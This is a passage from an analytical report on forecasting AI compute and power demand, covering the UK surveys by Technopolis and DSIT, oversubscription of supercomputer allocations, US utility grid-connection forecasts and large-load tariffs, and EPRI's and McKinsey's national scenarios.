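The forecaster lists the kinds of user, such as university research groups, companies and public bodies, and asks a sample of each how many GPU-hours they use now and how many they expect to need in some future year. An hour on an old chip does far less work than an hour on a new one, so the forecaster converts the answers into H100-hours. Then

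total demand = Σ (N_g × h_g × k_g) + hours for new users,

where N_g is the number of organisations in group g, h_g is the average number of hours per reply, and k_g corrects for organisations that did not reply. If a share ρ of the group replied, and the others use on average a fraction v of what the respondents use, then

k = ρ + (1 − ρ) × v.

Heavy users have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about compute, so v is probably below 1. Leaving out the correction means assuming that v equals 1. Using expected hours instead of current hours gives a forecast of the total.

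Suppose that a country has 2,000 university groups that use AI compute, and that 100 of them reply. Each reply then represents 20 groups.

| Groups that replied | GPU-hours each now | GPU-hours each in five years | National total now | National total in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 2.4 million | 7.2 million |
| 30 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 12 million | 36 million |
| 9 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 18 million | 54 million |
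| 1 | 1 million | 10 million | 20 million | 200 million |
| All 100 | | | 52 million | 297 million |

One group's reply accounts for 38% of the current total and two thirds of the future one. If that group is the only one of its size in the country, the forecaster should count it once instead of 20 times. The same answers then give totals of 34 million hours now and 108 million in five years.

Sampling luck matters about as much. If the country has 20 such groups, a random 5% sample misses all of them about 36% of the time, which gives an estimate of 33 million hours. About 26% of the time it includes two or more, which gives an estimate of 72 million or higher. The best remedy is to identify the largest users, survey all of them, and apply sampling weights only to the rest.

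Adjusting for non-response can nearly halve the estimate. With 5% of groups replying and v at 0.5, k is 0.525, which reduces 52 million hours to 27.5 million. New users often change the estimate less. If the number of light-use groups tripled from 1,200 to 3,600, the new groups would need 4.8 million hours, about as much as five more groups in the largest category.

Real projects vary just as much in how much compute they need. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes ten projects on Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest supercomputer, which opened in July 2025. An air-pollution model took two days on a single eight-GPU node, or 384 GPU-hours. A study of financial forecasting used 50,000 GPU-hours, and a project on language models for Welsh, Cornish and other British languages has used more than half a million. A company working on dementia diagnosis received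 access to a million GPU-hours, about 2,600 times what the air-pollution model used.

### The UK government's survey

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a national survey of this kind in late 2025. According to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site, the consultancy Technopolis won the £162,290 contract for a "bottom-up demand analysis", which ran from December 2025 to March 2026. Technopolis worked with another consultancy, London Economics, to estimate demand up to 2035.

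*UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, a questionnaire by Technopolis and London Economics, covers high-performance computing for AI "in terms of GPU requirements". It has four parts, on the respondent's background, current use, expected growth, and access and barriers to access. It takes 15 to 20 minutes, and each organisation or research group submits one consolidated reply.

Both choices cause problems later. A university could send one reply or two hundred, and no register lists the British research groups that use AI, so N_g in the formula is a guess. Counting in GPUs suits people who train models better than people who buy AI by the token. A group that pays for a coding agent cannot know how many GPU-hours its requests take.

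Technopolis recruited respondents partly through university computing teams and trade bodies. The University of Birmingham's *Your chance to shape funding into national AI and HPC infrastructure* reproduces the invitation letter, which told researchers that their answers would "directly shape how government invests" in compute. techUK's *Call for input* passed a similar request to technology companies, including those that only expected to use such compute in future. The promise of influence encourages people to reply, but also to overstate their needs. Respondents face no penalty for naming a high figure, and a high national total may lead the government to build a larger machine that they can use for free.

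In results published in November 2026, Technopolis estimated British demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year now and 1.1 trillion by 2031, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). Technopolis noted that it had probably overrepresented users of national facilities because of how it invited replies.

The current figure of 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year is hard to believe as a measure of use. It equals 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s running without a break. Between 12 and 16 million H100 equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, so a country with about 3% of the world's economy would have been using roughly a quarter of them or more. Three per cent of the operating stock would supply only 3 to 4 billion hours a year. Even in the newest racks, the chips needed would draw 3.1 to 3.8 GW of IT load, whereas the UK government cites a McKinsey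 estimate of 1.8 GW for 2024. Work that British users run in foreign data centres can't explain the gap, since the world stock includes those too. The figure makes more sense as unconstrained demand, but then it needs to specify a price.

Another of the study's results fits the total even less well. Technopolis estimates that national programmes meet around 15% of the UK's demand for advanced compute, which would be at least 5 billion of the 33 to 40 billion hours a year. Isambard-AI has about 5,500 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100, so it can supply at most 48 million hours a year, and Dawn, the other machine in the government's AI Research Resource (AIRR), is much smaller. The 15% is probably a share of the use reported by respondents, many of whom used national facilities, while the total must cover far more of the economy.

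Scaling up can produce totals of that size. A typical grant of time on a national machine might be 100,000 hours. A forecaster who used that as the average for 350,000 firms that use some AI would get 35 billion hours, although most of those firms probably just buy chatbot subscriptions.

The projected growth, by contrast, is modest. The 2031 figure is 28 to 33 times the current one, so demand would roughly double every year from 2026, while the world's capacity has been more than tripling each year. The estimate for 2031 may therefore be more accurate than the estimate for today. Demand that started at 3.7 billion hours and grew 3.1-fold a year would also reach 1.1 trillion hours in 2031, if chip production kept up its recent pace for five years.

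Planners can't size a public machine from this total. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) describes a planned £750 million supercomputer that will need 20 to 30 MW when complete. With today's chips and a PUE of 1.3, it would supply 160 to 245 million H100-hours a year, about 0.02% of the forecast for 2031. The study's findings on where people get their compute are more useful. Almost half of the surveyed users have access through local or private clusters, industry relies heavily on commercial cloud services, and national facilities provide just under a third of academic use. The recruitment bias probably inflates that last share, but errors in scaling up to the whole country affect it much less than they affect the total.

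Technopolis also searched five years of publication records for references to AI and found the fastest growth, more than 200%, in the arts and humanities. It concluded that future demand will probably be spread across disciplines. Users may well be spread this way, but a paper that mentions AI may have needed only a chatbot, and a field can triple its light users without adding much to total compute demand.

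### Earlier reviews of scientists' needs

The US Department of Energy found a way around much of the weighting problem. From 2009 it held reviews, one scientific field at a time, for its computing centre NERSC in California. Scientists wrote case studies that gave the hours they were using and the hours they would need in a target year. NERSC knew from its own accounts how much of each field's computing these projects did, so it could scale up by hours instead of by number of groups:

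field's need = hours the case studies require ÷ their share of the field's current use.

If projects that use 60% of a field's hours expect to need 300 million hours, the estimate for the whole field is 500 million. This avoids the problem in the example above, where one very large project was counted as if there were 19 others like it. The method assumes that the remaining projects will grow at the same rate, and it misses anyone who isn't yet a user. Between 2015 and 2017 the department ran similar reviews for six of its research programmes, looking ahead to about 2025.

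Europe's equivalent came from PRACE, the partnership through which European countries shared their largest supercomputers. In 2012 and again in 2018, it published a "scientific case" in which panels of researchers described the problems that bigger machines would let them solve. Such documents are written to win funding as well as to forecast demand, so their figures may be too high.

These estimates are difficult to check against later use, because scientists can't use more hours than the machine has. For example, the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* reports that almost 60 projects used around 100,000 GPU-hours in total on the small first phase in early 2025, or about 1,700 each. Around 1,000 projects used the full machine in its first year, averaging about 43,000 hours each if it ran at 90% of capacity throughout. Researchers' needs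 can hardly have grown 25-fold in a year, so most of the increase must reflect the hours available.

The expert panel for the UK's 2023 Future of Compute review recommended a public AI resource with at least 3,000 top-specification GPUs. According to *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026), Isambard-AI alone now runs at more than 90% of capacity, which keeps about 5,000 chips busy. On this rough comparison, use has passed the recommended minimum by about two thirds, so experts don't always ask for too much. However, this panel was recommending a purchase that ministers might approve, so it had less reason to name everything that researchers could use.

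### Applications to full machines

Operators and ministers also cite applications for compute as evidence of demand. The oversubscription ratio is the hours requested divided by the hours on offer. A cluster described as "350% oversubscribed" may have received requests for 3.5 or 4.5 times its available hours, because people calculate the percentage differently. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours in three months. The government-backed fund took this as a clear signal of demand and doubled the compute available to its start-ups.

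The 67 million hours would keep the whole of Isambard-AI busy for 1.4 years. The average application was for about 335,000 hours, which would cost $450,000 to $650,000 at the rental prices Meta and Anthropic are thought to have paid. AIRR charges nothing, and many of these start-ups might not have paid that much. Olson cites a survey from May 2026 in which 87% of Isambard-AI's users were doing work they could not have done without free access. Applications therefore measure the demand curve D(p) only at a price of zero. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the centre that runs the machine, told Olson that charging a fee would push out some socially valuable projects. That is a fair reason to keep access free, but it means forecasters can't tell from applications how much compute users would want if they had to pay.

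The rules of each call also affect how much people request. Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists a route for up to 10,000 GPU-hours, one for small and medium-sized companies for up to 20,000, and an open route that starts at 50,000. A university group that needs 30,000 hours must therefore request at most 10,000 or at least 50,000. In an earlier call, UKRI, the UK's public research funder, offered 2 million hours in awards of 50,000 to 150,000. Forty applications for the minimum would have used up the budget. A hundred applications averaging 100,000 hours would make such a call five times oversubscribed, but only twice oversubscribed if the budget were 5 million.

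Applicants also pad their requests when they expect cuts. If everyone expects to receive half of what they ask for, everyone asks for double, and the ratio doubles although nobody needs more. Padding should be less of a problem at AIRR, where a committee ranks applications by quality, than at facilities that cut every request in proportion. There is little evidence on how much applicants pad. TechInformed describes a team that had used around 30% of its 13,000 allocated hours on Isambard-AI, but the team's work was still under way, so it may have gone on to use the rest.

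Calls for time on a machine can be oversubscribed even when the machine has enough capacity. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that every call for access to Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed. Yet Salmon reports that London Economics, which evaluated AIRR's early operation for the government, found capacity sufficient to meet users' demand in the period it studied. Both can be true because each call offers only part of the machine's time. London Economics added that demand was already beginning to look constrained as Sovereign AI's start-ups received their allocations.

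A shortage can also affect only one kind of chip. The University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026) reports that Bede, a cluster shared by universities in northern England, has too many users on its newest Nvidia nodes and too few on its older V100 GPUs. Counting only applications for the new nodes would make the whole cluster look full.

Other errors make applications understate need. Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) describes Australian academics who have turned to private facilities because the public supercomputers are overstretched. The count misses people who stop applying to public machines, and groups that never apply because a committee would take too long to decide. There are probably more of them the longer a machine stays full, so applications can fall while need rises.

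### When to ask and when to extrapolate

A survey is more useful than a trend when there is no trend to fit, or when past use was limited by what the machine could supply. It can also find requirements that don't appear in usage logs. The dementia company on Isambard-AI, for example, trains on patient data from the National Health Service and wanted to keep the data on British machines. A trend in total GPU-hours can't show how much demand comes from users who would turn down a cheaper foreign cloud. Large users often know their next big project a year or so ahead, and a planner may learn more from interviewing the twenty biggest than from sending out a thousand short questionnaires.

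Non-binding answers are better evidence of what kinds of users to expect than of how many compute hours they will need. UKRI used such answers in this way in its *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*, which opened in January 2025, to learn about users' different requirements and design the first main call.

Companies' stated plans are weaker evidence still, because companies may not fully use the equipment they buy. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), a survey of organisations with at least 100 employees, found that 63% planned to adopt a new, additional or replacement AI computing platform within a year. Among those running AI in production, 81% said that their GPUs sat idle at least half the time. A forecaster who assumed that these GPUs ran at full capacity would overstate most of these companies' compute use at least twofold.

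Surveys fail when the technology changes faster than users can imagine. Most of the surge in agent use among OpenAI's researchers came after Technopolis's contract ended in March 2026. A British research group that answered the questionnaire honestly that winter could hardly have allowed for a change of that size within the year, let alone by 2035. For dates that far ahead, respondents can only extrapolate from their own experience, and they have less data than the forecaster surveying them.

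## Forecasting from utility plans and grid connection requests

A developer who plans a data centre applies to the local electric utility for a number of megawatts, and must eventually sign a contract and pay for a connection to get the power. The utility's planners forecast how much of that demand to expect and when. Wilson and Meyer (2025), in *Forecasting for Large Loads*, reviewed more than two dozen such forecasts for the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a non-profit association of grid engineers. They think open requests in the United States probably total several hundred gigawatts. Utilities' forecasts add up to only 166 GW of growth in peak demand from all causes by 2030, so planners discount the requests heavily.

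### From requests to megawatts

For decades utilities forecast demand by fitting regressions to past load, weather and economic growth. Data centres follow neither the local population nor the local economy, so planners now forecast them project by project:

load in year t = Σ R × p × s × r(t).

For each project, R is the capacity the customer requested, p is the probability that the project goes ahead, s is the share of R that it draws once fully running, and r(t) is the share of its ramp-up completed by year t. If the site opens late, r(t) starts later. A load factor, here average draw divided by peak draw, converts the load into annual electricity use.

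The probability p rises as a project passes the utility's milestones. An interconnection request only starts engineering studies. A letter of authorisation usually commits the customer to help pay for new grid equipment, and an electric service agreement is the final contract for supply. Every utility Wilson and Meyer interviewed counts contracted projects, but utilities disagree about which milestone makes a project "contracted". Exelon, which owns the utilities in Chicago and Philadelphia, starts from 20 GW of projects with financial and construction commitments, reduces them to 14 GW, and excludes another 45 GW without contracts.

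Suppose a utility has requests for 6,000 MW, with 1,000 MW under signed contracts, 2,000 MW in active applications and 3,000 MW in enquiries. In its middle case, the California Energy Commission gives contracted projects a 70% chance of completion, active applications 33% and enquiries zero. It also assumes that a finished site draws 67% of the capacity it requested, a figure from one utility's records. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, assumes that a data centre adds 20% of its peak load each year. If the contracted sites open in 2027 and the others in 2028, the 2030 forecast is as follows.

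| Stage | Requested (MW) | Chance of completion | Share drawn | Load when fully running (MW) | Ramp-up completed by 2030 | Load in 2030 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 1,000 | 70% | 67% | 469 | 80% | 375 |
| Application | 2,000 | 33% | 67% | 442 | 60% | 265 |
| Enquiry | 3,000 | 0% | | 0 | | 0 |
| Total | 6,000 | | | 911 | | 640 |

Without the discounts the forecast would be 6,000 MW, more than nine times as much. Most of the difference comes from the discount for the chance of completion, which alone cuts 6,000 MW to 1,360 MW. The size of that discount is also a matter of judgement. California's low case includes only half of the contracted load, which gives about 270 MW in 2030. Its high case includes all the contracted load, half of the applications and a tenth of the enquiries, which gives about 1,020 MW if the enquiries become sites that open in 2029. Timing matters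 less, but if every site in the middle case opens a year late, the 2030 load falls from 640 MW to about 460 MW.

This kind of average suits a region with hundreds of projects better than a small utility with three. If the 1,000 MW of contracts is a single site, it will draw either 536 MW in 2030 or nothing, not the 375 MW in the table. Sites of 1 GW or more account for about half of the data-centre load that developers plan to connect in the next few years. Santee Cooper, a public utility in South Carolina, accounts for this uncertainty by simulating many combinations of projects that go ahead, shrink or are delayed. Its 2024 simulation gave a 73% chance that new large customers would draw between 600 and 1,200 MW in 2030, and a 14% chance that they would draw more. These percentages are only as reliable as the input probabilities, which come largely from staff who score each project on things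 like land, permits and financing.

Few utilities have enough records to forecast data centre demand the way Dominion does in Virginia. Dominion has more than eleven years of data on its data centres. It fits a separate statistical model to each of its seven largest customers and one more to all the rest. It adopted this method after deciding that its weighted forecast of contracted projects was too conservative.

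### The national totals

Planning areas file their forecasts with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity. Grid Strategies, a consulting firm, has added up the filings every year since 2023, often including updates that utilities publish after filing. The usually quoted figures for expected five-year growth in US peak demand mix totals with and without these updates. They rise from about 23 GW in 2022 to 38 GW in 2023, 128 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025.

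| Year of forecast | Five-year growth, FERC filings only | With later updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 23–24 GW | |
| 2023 | 38–39 GW | |
| 2024 | 64–67 GW | 116–128 GW |
| 2025 | about 150 GW | 166 GW |

The 128 GW is the sum of 67 GW in the filings and 61 GW of updates (Utility Dive, 2024). *Strategic Industries Surging* (Wilson, Zimmerman and Gramlich, 2025), a set of slides from two months later, puts the total at 116 GW. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) shows 64 GW for 2024 because it leaves out the updates and moves the five-year window to 2025–2030. Its 166 GW, however, includes a 16 GW update from SPP, the grid operator for the central plains. The growth forecast in the filings alone more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, but the totals with updates rose by only 30% to 40%. Some of the jump in the filings came from utilities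 adding growth they already knew about.

At the end of August 2026, Grid Strategies' *Load Growth Forecast Reports* page still listed the November 2025 edition as the latest. Earlier editions came out in December.

Texas accounts for 53 GW of the 166 GW, and the four largest regional forecasts together account for nearly three quarters. Wilson and colleagues attribute roughly 90 GW to data centres, 30 GW to factories, 10 GW to oil, gas and mining, and 30 GW to everything else, including electric cars and heating. They had to use a good deal of judgement because utilities define these categories differently. No public utility forecast separates AI from other data-centre load, so anyone converting the 90 GW into AI compute must first assume what share of it is for AI.

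Two other estimates are lower than the utilities' forecasts. Cleanview, which tracks individual projects, listed about 60 GW of data centres due to open before 2029. The investment bank TD Cowen projected 65 GW of new demand by 2030 from expected chip shipments. Wilson and colleagues conclude that utilities have overstated data-centre growth by about 25 GW, which would reduce the national total to 141 GW. "We think the data center number is too high," John Wilson told Latitude Media (*One US load growth estimate quadrupled in just two years*).

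Neither benchmark is strong enough to settle the size of the error. Cleanview's count stops two years before the utilities' forecast does and may miss projects, and TD Cowen published its projection in mid-2024, well over a year before the forecasts it is supposed to check. (Testing regional forecasts against the world's supply of chips is a more general method, and a later section applies it.)

### Why utilities may expect too much

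Developers often apply to several utilities for one data centre and build wherever they can get power first. *Strategic Perspectives on U.S. Electric Demand Growth*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that developers may also hold informal talks with many utilities at once about a single project. If a developer files the same 1 GW project with four utilities and each gives it a 33% chance of being built, their forecasts add up to 1.3 GW, though the project can add 1 GW at most. Applying the completion rate of past projects corrects for this double counting only if developers file as many duplicates now as they did then, and the rush for power has probably made them file more.

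Other requests come from speculators who have a site but no customer. Even serious developers ask for more than they will use. The owner of a multi-tenant data centre doesn't know what its tenants will install, so it requests enough power for the most demanding of them. Developers also tend to apply before they have finished their engineering plans and assume that servers and transformers will arrive on time.

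These errors do not cancel out when Grid Strategies adds up the forecasts, because utilities rely on similar assumptions about completion and timing, and their customers wait for the same chips and electrical equipment. Wilson and Meyer warn that small errors in each forecast could add up to a large one nationally. This is the shared error σ_c² from the opening section.

Utilities also have a financial reason to accept high forecasts. Most regulated utilities in the United States earn a return on the capital they invest, so a forecast of fast growth helps them justify building more. If the load never arrives, other customers may pay for the unused plant, as they did after utilities over-built power stations in the 1970s. In one review of a utility's long-term plan, objectors complained that the reference case doubled peak load "without a single signed contract with a data center". Planners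 also have a reason to forecast high because a utility that forecasts too little risks shortages and the blame for them.

The forecasts of electricity use look even higher than those of peak demand. Utilities expect annual use to grow by 1,394 TWh by 2030, and

1,394 ÷ (166 × 8.76) = 96%,

so the new load would have to run almost flat out all year. Dominion measured a load factor of 82% for its large data centres in 2024, and Duke Energy plans for 80%. At 81%, the same 166 GW would use about 1,180 TWh. The difference of more than 210 TWh exceeds what all US data centres used in 2024, by EPRI's estimate. Part of the high ratio has an innocent explanation, because demand that grows outside the summer peak raises annual use without raising the peak. In New York, where electric heating is spreading, the ratio is 150%. The Texas forecast works out at 107%, which no single customer could reach.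 The error therefore matters mostly to those who plan fuel and power stations, and to anyone who works back from utilities' terawatt-hours to computing. It says little about whether 166 GW is too high.

### Why they may expect too little

The figures of several hundred gigawatts that critics quote are totals for the pipeline of requests. In *Increasing the Certainty and Transparency of Load Forecasts*, a talk to state energy officials, Wilson (2026) said that a utility's forecast almost never equals its pipeline, though some smaller utilities may be exceptions.

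Forecasts that count only contracts also miss customers who have not yet applied, especially in later years. In the national filings, growth falls from 30 GW in 2030 to 12 GW in 2033, mostly because few developers apply that far ahead. PacifiCorp, a utility in the western states, now leaves new data centres out of its main forecast because it expects them to bring their own power. Sites with on-site generation make up only 9% of the planned data centre projects that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie tracks, but a third of the capacity. A forecast of AI compute based on utility figures would leave out much of the compute at those sites.

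Utilities have recently underestimated demand growth. In 2022 they expected peak demand to grow by 18 GW by 2025, but by 2025 they put the growth at 25 GW, more than a third higher. This is fair evidence that utilities were slow to notice the first wave of data centres, but it is a weak reason to trust their 2025 forecasts, because those contain many more speculative requests than the 2022 forecasts did.

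Outside forecasts have risen too. Walton (2026), in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*, reports that the research firm BloombergNEF expects US data centres to need about 118 GW in 2030 and 207 GW in 2033. These figures are total demand, whereas the utilities' 90 GW is growth. If existing data centres account for about 40 GW, BloombergNEF's forecast implies growth of nearly 80 GW by 2030, which is closer to the utilities' figure than either of the 2025 benchmarks is.

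Discounting a request for power can also cause the lower demand that the utility forecasts. STACK Infrastructure, a data-centre operator, has complained that it could not lease all of a finished building because of the weighting factors used by Silicon Valley Power, a Californian utility. The utility planned for much less power than STACK had requested, and tenants would not sign for power that the utility did not plan to deliver. The forecast therefore limited the capacity K used earlier.

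Near-term forecasts show slower growth than the utilities expect. The utilities' 2025 forecasts have US electricity use growing 5.7% a year until 2030. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reports that the US Energy Information Administration expects growth of 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027. To reach the utilities' total on time, use would have to grow by more than 8% a year from 2028 to 2030, about as fast as in the 1950s. The utilities' date looks less believable than their eventual total. Project delays of two or three years would explain most of the gap, even if no projects were cancelled.

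### Texas and the mid-Atlantic

ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of Texas, found that 55.4% of the large projects due to enter service in 2024 were running by February 2025, and that data centres due to open between 2022 and 2024 drew 49.8% of the capacity they had requested. In 2025 the state's transmission companies submitted forecasts totalling 117 GW of large loads in 2030, which ERCOT cut to 48 GW.

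Multiplying 117 GW by both measured rates would give only 32 GW, so ERCOT's cut was smaller than its own record might suggest. The smaller cut is reasonable because a project that missed its date is often delayed rather than cancelled (the average delay was 218 days), and some of the data centres behind the 49.8% figure were probably still adding servers. Applying that percentage and then a separate ramp-up would therefore count the same shortfall twice.

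PJM, the grid operator for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, vetted requests for data centres and other large loads more closely for its latest forecast. Wilson and colleagues had noted in November 2025 that adjustments PJM was considering could add as much as 27 GW to its forecast for 2030. PJM's *Load Forecast Report* (2026), published in January, lowered the expected peaks through 2032, partly because of the closer vetting, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). For summer 2026, changes to large loads lowered the previous year's forecast by 0.7%, a weaker economy by 0.5% and slower sales of electric vehicles by 0.1%. Large loads thus account for a little over 1 GW of a cut of about 2 GW. The cut is small next to the 27 GW that PJM might have added for 2030, and PJM still expects strong growth over 20 years.

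### Deposits, tariffs and better data

In September 2025, FERC's chairman asked the regional grid operators how they screen large connection requests and avoid counting the same request twice. Three months later, ESIG's report made ten recommendations, the first of which is to estimate separately whether a project will be completed, when it will open, what share of its requested power it will draw, how quickly it will ramp up, and its load factor. Many utilities now apply a single discount instead. A utility that cuts 1,500 MW of requests to 500 MW may expect one project in three to open at full size, or all of them to open at a third of their requested size. Both forecasts total 500 MW, but the first requires one large connection and the second requires several small ones.

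To address the shortage of evidence, Wilson and Meyer also recommend that utilities classify customers in the same way, check old forecasts against metered demand, and pool anonymised records in a national database. A utility with no data centres could then use Dominion's or ERCOT's experience in place of staff judgement. Wilson and Meyer also want planners to consider what happens if customers leave after the grid is built, since they found no forecast that did so. *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Center* (2025), by the energy consultancy E3, likewise recommends planning for several scenarios and designing rates that reward flexible customers.

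Some planners now ask developers about duplicate requests. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires applicants to disclose other sites they are considering in Texas, but not sites in other states. MISO looks for identical blueprints filed in different places and lowers the probability it assigns to each project.

Charging large customers for a place in the queue may work better than asking them about their plans. Many utilities and state regulators have introduced special tariffs for large loads, which typically include a minimum bill, a long contract and a security deposit. The terms below date from November 2025.

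| Utility | Customers covered | Minimum bill | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana Michigan Power | 70 MW at one site, or 150 MW in total | 80% of contracted capacity or of previous peak | at least 12 years after ramp-up |
| Santee Cooper | 50 MW or more | all contracted capacity for 5 years, then less | 15 years |
| Dominion (proposed) | 25 MW or more, load factor of at least 75% | 85% for the grid, 60% for generation | 14 years |

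Dominion's proposal would also require $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt, with some exemptions. On those terms, a developer with open requests for 1 GW at each of five sites would have to put up $7.5 billion. AEP Ohio, which serves much of Ohio, bills new data centres above 25 MW for up to 85% of the capacity they contract for, even if they don't use it. After regulators approved this tariff, the utility's data-centre requests fell from 30 GW to 13 GW.

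That drop is the best evidence that many requests were speculative, or at least that developers would not back them with money. Applications for free supercomputer time can overstate demand for the same reason. But some of the missing 17 GW may have moved to a utility with easier terms, in which case national demand fell by less. *Data Centers and the US Grid*, a collection of Utility Dive's reporting, describes such tariffs as spreading, which should leave developers fewer places to go. Wilson and Meyer caution that it will take a decade or more to know whether the new rules protected other customers.

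A utility that adopts a strict tariff but keeps its old weighting factors for discounting requests will underestimate demand. A customer that must pay for 85% of its contracted capacity has little reason to request twice what it needs, so the remaining projects should draw more than the 50% of requested capacity that ERCOT measured.

### EPRI's scenarios from building sites

EPRI avoids the utilities' queues and counts sites. Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, in *Powering Intelligence*, a brief on EPRI's 2026 scenarios, describe how EPRI collected data for each state on data centres that are operating, under construction or announced. In effect, the scenarios add

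operating capacity + a × under construction + b × advanced planning + c × early planning,

where a, b and c are the shares that developers complete by 2030. The low, medium and high scenarios differ in these shares.

US data centres had 35–44 GW of nominal IT capacity in 2024, and EPRI expects 56–132 GW in 2030. It expects their electricity use, including cryptocurrency mining, to grow from 177–192 TWh to about 380–790 TWh, or 9–17% of the national total. The new range is about 60% higher than the one EPRI published in 2024. Blanford and colleagues attribute the increase to record development over the previous 18 months.

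Electricity use in these scenarios grows faster than capacity. In 2024 the average draw, cooling included, was about 53% of nominal IT capacity (184 TWh from roughly 40 GW). In 2030 it is 77% in the low scenario and 68% in the high one, if the low and high capacity figures correspond to the low and high energy figures. EPRI may be right that newer sites will use more of their capacity, since AI training keeps servers busier than ordinary computing does. At the 2024 ratio, however, the capacity projected for 2030 would use only about 260–615 TWh, so EPRI's energy figures depend on its assumption about utilization.

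Counting sites gives more local detail than a national chip model. Data centres in Virginia could use 39–57% of the state's electricity in 2030, mostly because of projects already under construction or in advanced planning. In the medium scenario, data centres use more than a fifth of the electricity in eight states, compared with only Virginia today.

Blanford and colleagues advise planners to treat announced capacity as a "pipeline indicator" rather than a forecast of near-term peak load. Announcements usually give the nominal capacity of the computing equipment. Cooling adds to that load, but slow ramp-up, uneven use, on-site generators and agreements to cut demand at busy hours reduce what the grid must supply at its peak. A campus announced at 1 GW might need up to 1.3 GW with cooling. In its second year, with 40% of its ramp-up complete and 67% of its capacity in use, it would draw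 about 0.35 GW. If it could run entirely on its own gas turbines, it might take nothing from the grid in the peak hour while doing the same amount of computing.

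## A national estimate step by step: the United Kingdom

The British government has published a national estimate detailed enough for outsiders to check much of it. The consultancy McKinsey built the model for DSIT, which published the results in an evidence annex to its July 2025 compute plan. McKinsey combined most of the methods described so far. It used a per-user formula for consumers, a spending formula for businesses, an extrapolation of training costs and forecasts of chip shipments. It separately forecast how much data-centre capacity developers would build.

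In the medium scenario, demand, measured as IT load, rises from 1.8 GW in 2024 to 9.6 GW in 2035. It reaches 7.4 GW in the low scenario and 13.6 GW in the high one. The scenarios differ in how fast people adopt AI and how the technology develops.

| Demand (GW of IT load) | 2024 | 2035, low | 2035, medium | 2035, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, private sector | | 4.8 | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| AI, public sector | | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
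| All AI | about 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| Traditional computing | about 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Total | 1.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 13.6 |

### The components of demand

For business inference, McKinsey estimated how much work generative AI could automate in each industry and what that would be worth. It combined this with the industry's adoption rate and the computing needs of typical uses to estimate firms' spending, which it converted into gigawatts using an operating cost per watt. DSIT published none of these inputs, but elsewhere in the annex it puts the yearly cost of running a data centre in London at £9.50 per watt. That is about $13 at mid-2025 exchange rates, close to the $14 derived earlier from OpenAI's spending.

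The same conversion can be reversed to estimate cost from power demand. At £9.50 a watt, the 7.2 GW of AI demand in the medium scenario would cost £68 billion a year, and the 11.2 GW in the high scenario £106 billion. DSIT puts the British AI sector's gross value added at £11.8 billion in 2024. Spending on compute and gross value added are different measures, and the cost per watt may fall, but someone in Britain would have to pay several times what the sector now produces.

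For consumer inference, McKinsey multiplied the number of times a day that a connected person would use a language model by the compute each interaction needs. At the rates in the earlier example of a billion chat users, 60 million people would use an average of only 6 MW for chat. DSIT reports that compute per token may grow by up to 1.3 times a year, or 3.7-fold over five years, so consumers would still need far more or far longer interactions to reach even 1 GW. The annex doesn't separate business from consumer inference, so it doesn't show how much consumer demand McKinsey assumed.

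These components and other kinds of inference make up most of the forecast demand. DSIT expects inference to grow from 16% of total UK compute demand in 2023 to between 57% and 71% in 2035. If the 57% share applies to the low scenario and the 71% share to the high scenario, inference accounts for 4.2 GW and 9.7 GW respectively. That is about 85% of AI demand in both cases, and leaves 0.8 GW and 1.5 GW for training and all other AI work.

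To estimate demand for training both frontier and smaller models, McKinsey took the known training costs of developers such as OpenAI, compared them with those of similar companies, and projected them forward at past growth rates. DSIT cites growth of 2.6 times a year since 2016. Five more years at that rate would multiply costs 119-fold, and the British totals clearly do not grow that much. DSIT notes that its comparison of demand and supply excludes significant growth in frontier training in the UK, so a single large training site would add to the estimated demand.

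McKinsey converted training costs to gigawatts with the same cost per watt, and an example in the annex shows how inaccurate that conversion can be. DSIT estimates that training GPT-4 in Britain would have cost about £9.5 billion, a figure it reached by adding a £32 million training run to the cost of operating a 1 GW data centre for a year. But according to the same annex, GPT-4's training needed only 10 to 100 MW. Even a full year at that power would cost £95 million to £950 million.

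McKinsey estimated "other accelerated" work, such as recommendation systems, by subtracting generative AI from world demand for AI servers, an estimate informed by forecasts of Nvidia's shipments. This method magnifies errors in the generative AI estimate. For example, if shipments imply 5 GW of AI work and generative AI takes 4 GW, overestimating generative AI by 10% cuts the remainder from 1 GW to 0.6 GW. The total stays at 5 GW, so the error doesn't show up there.

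Traditional computing demand is estimated from world shipments of ordinary processors and grows 6% a year. It is 2.4 GW in all three scenarios, so the published range excludes any uncertainty in this component, which makes up a quarter of the medium total. For the public sector, McKinsey applied the method it used for businesses to public services, healthcare and defence.

### After 2030

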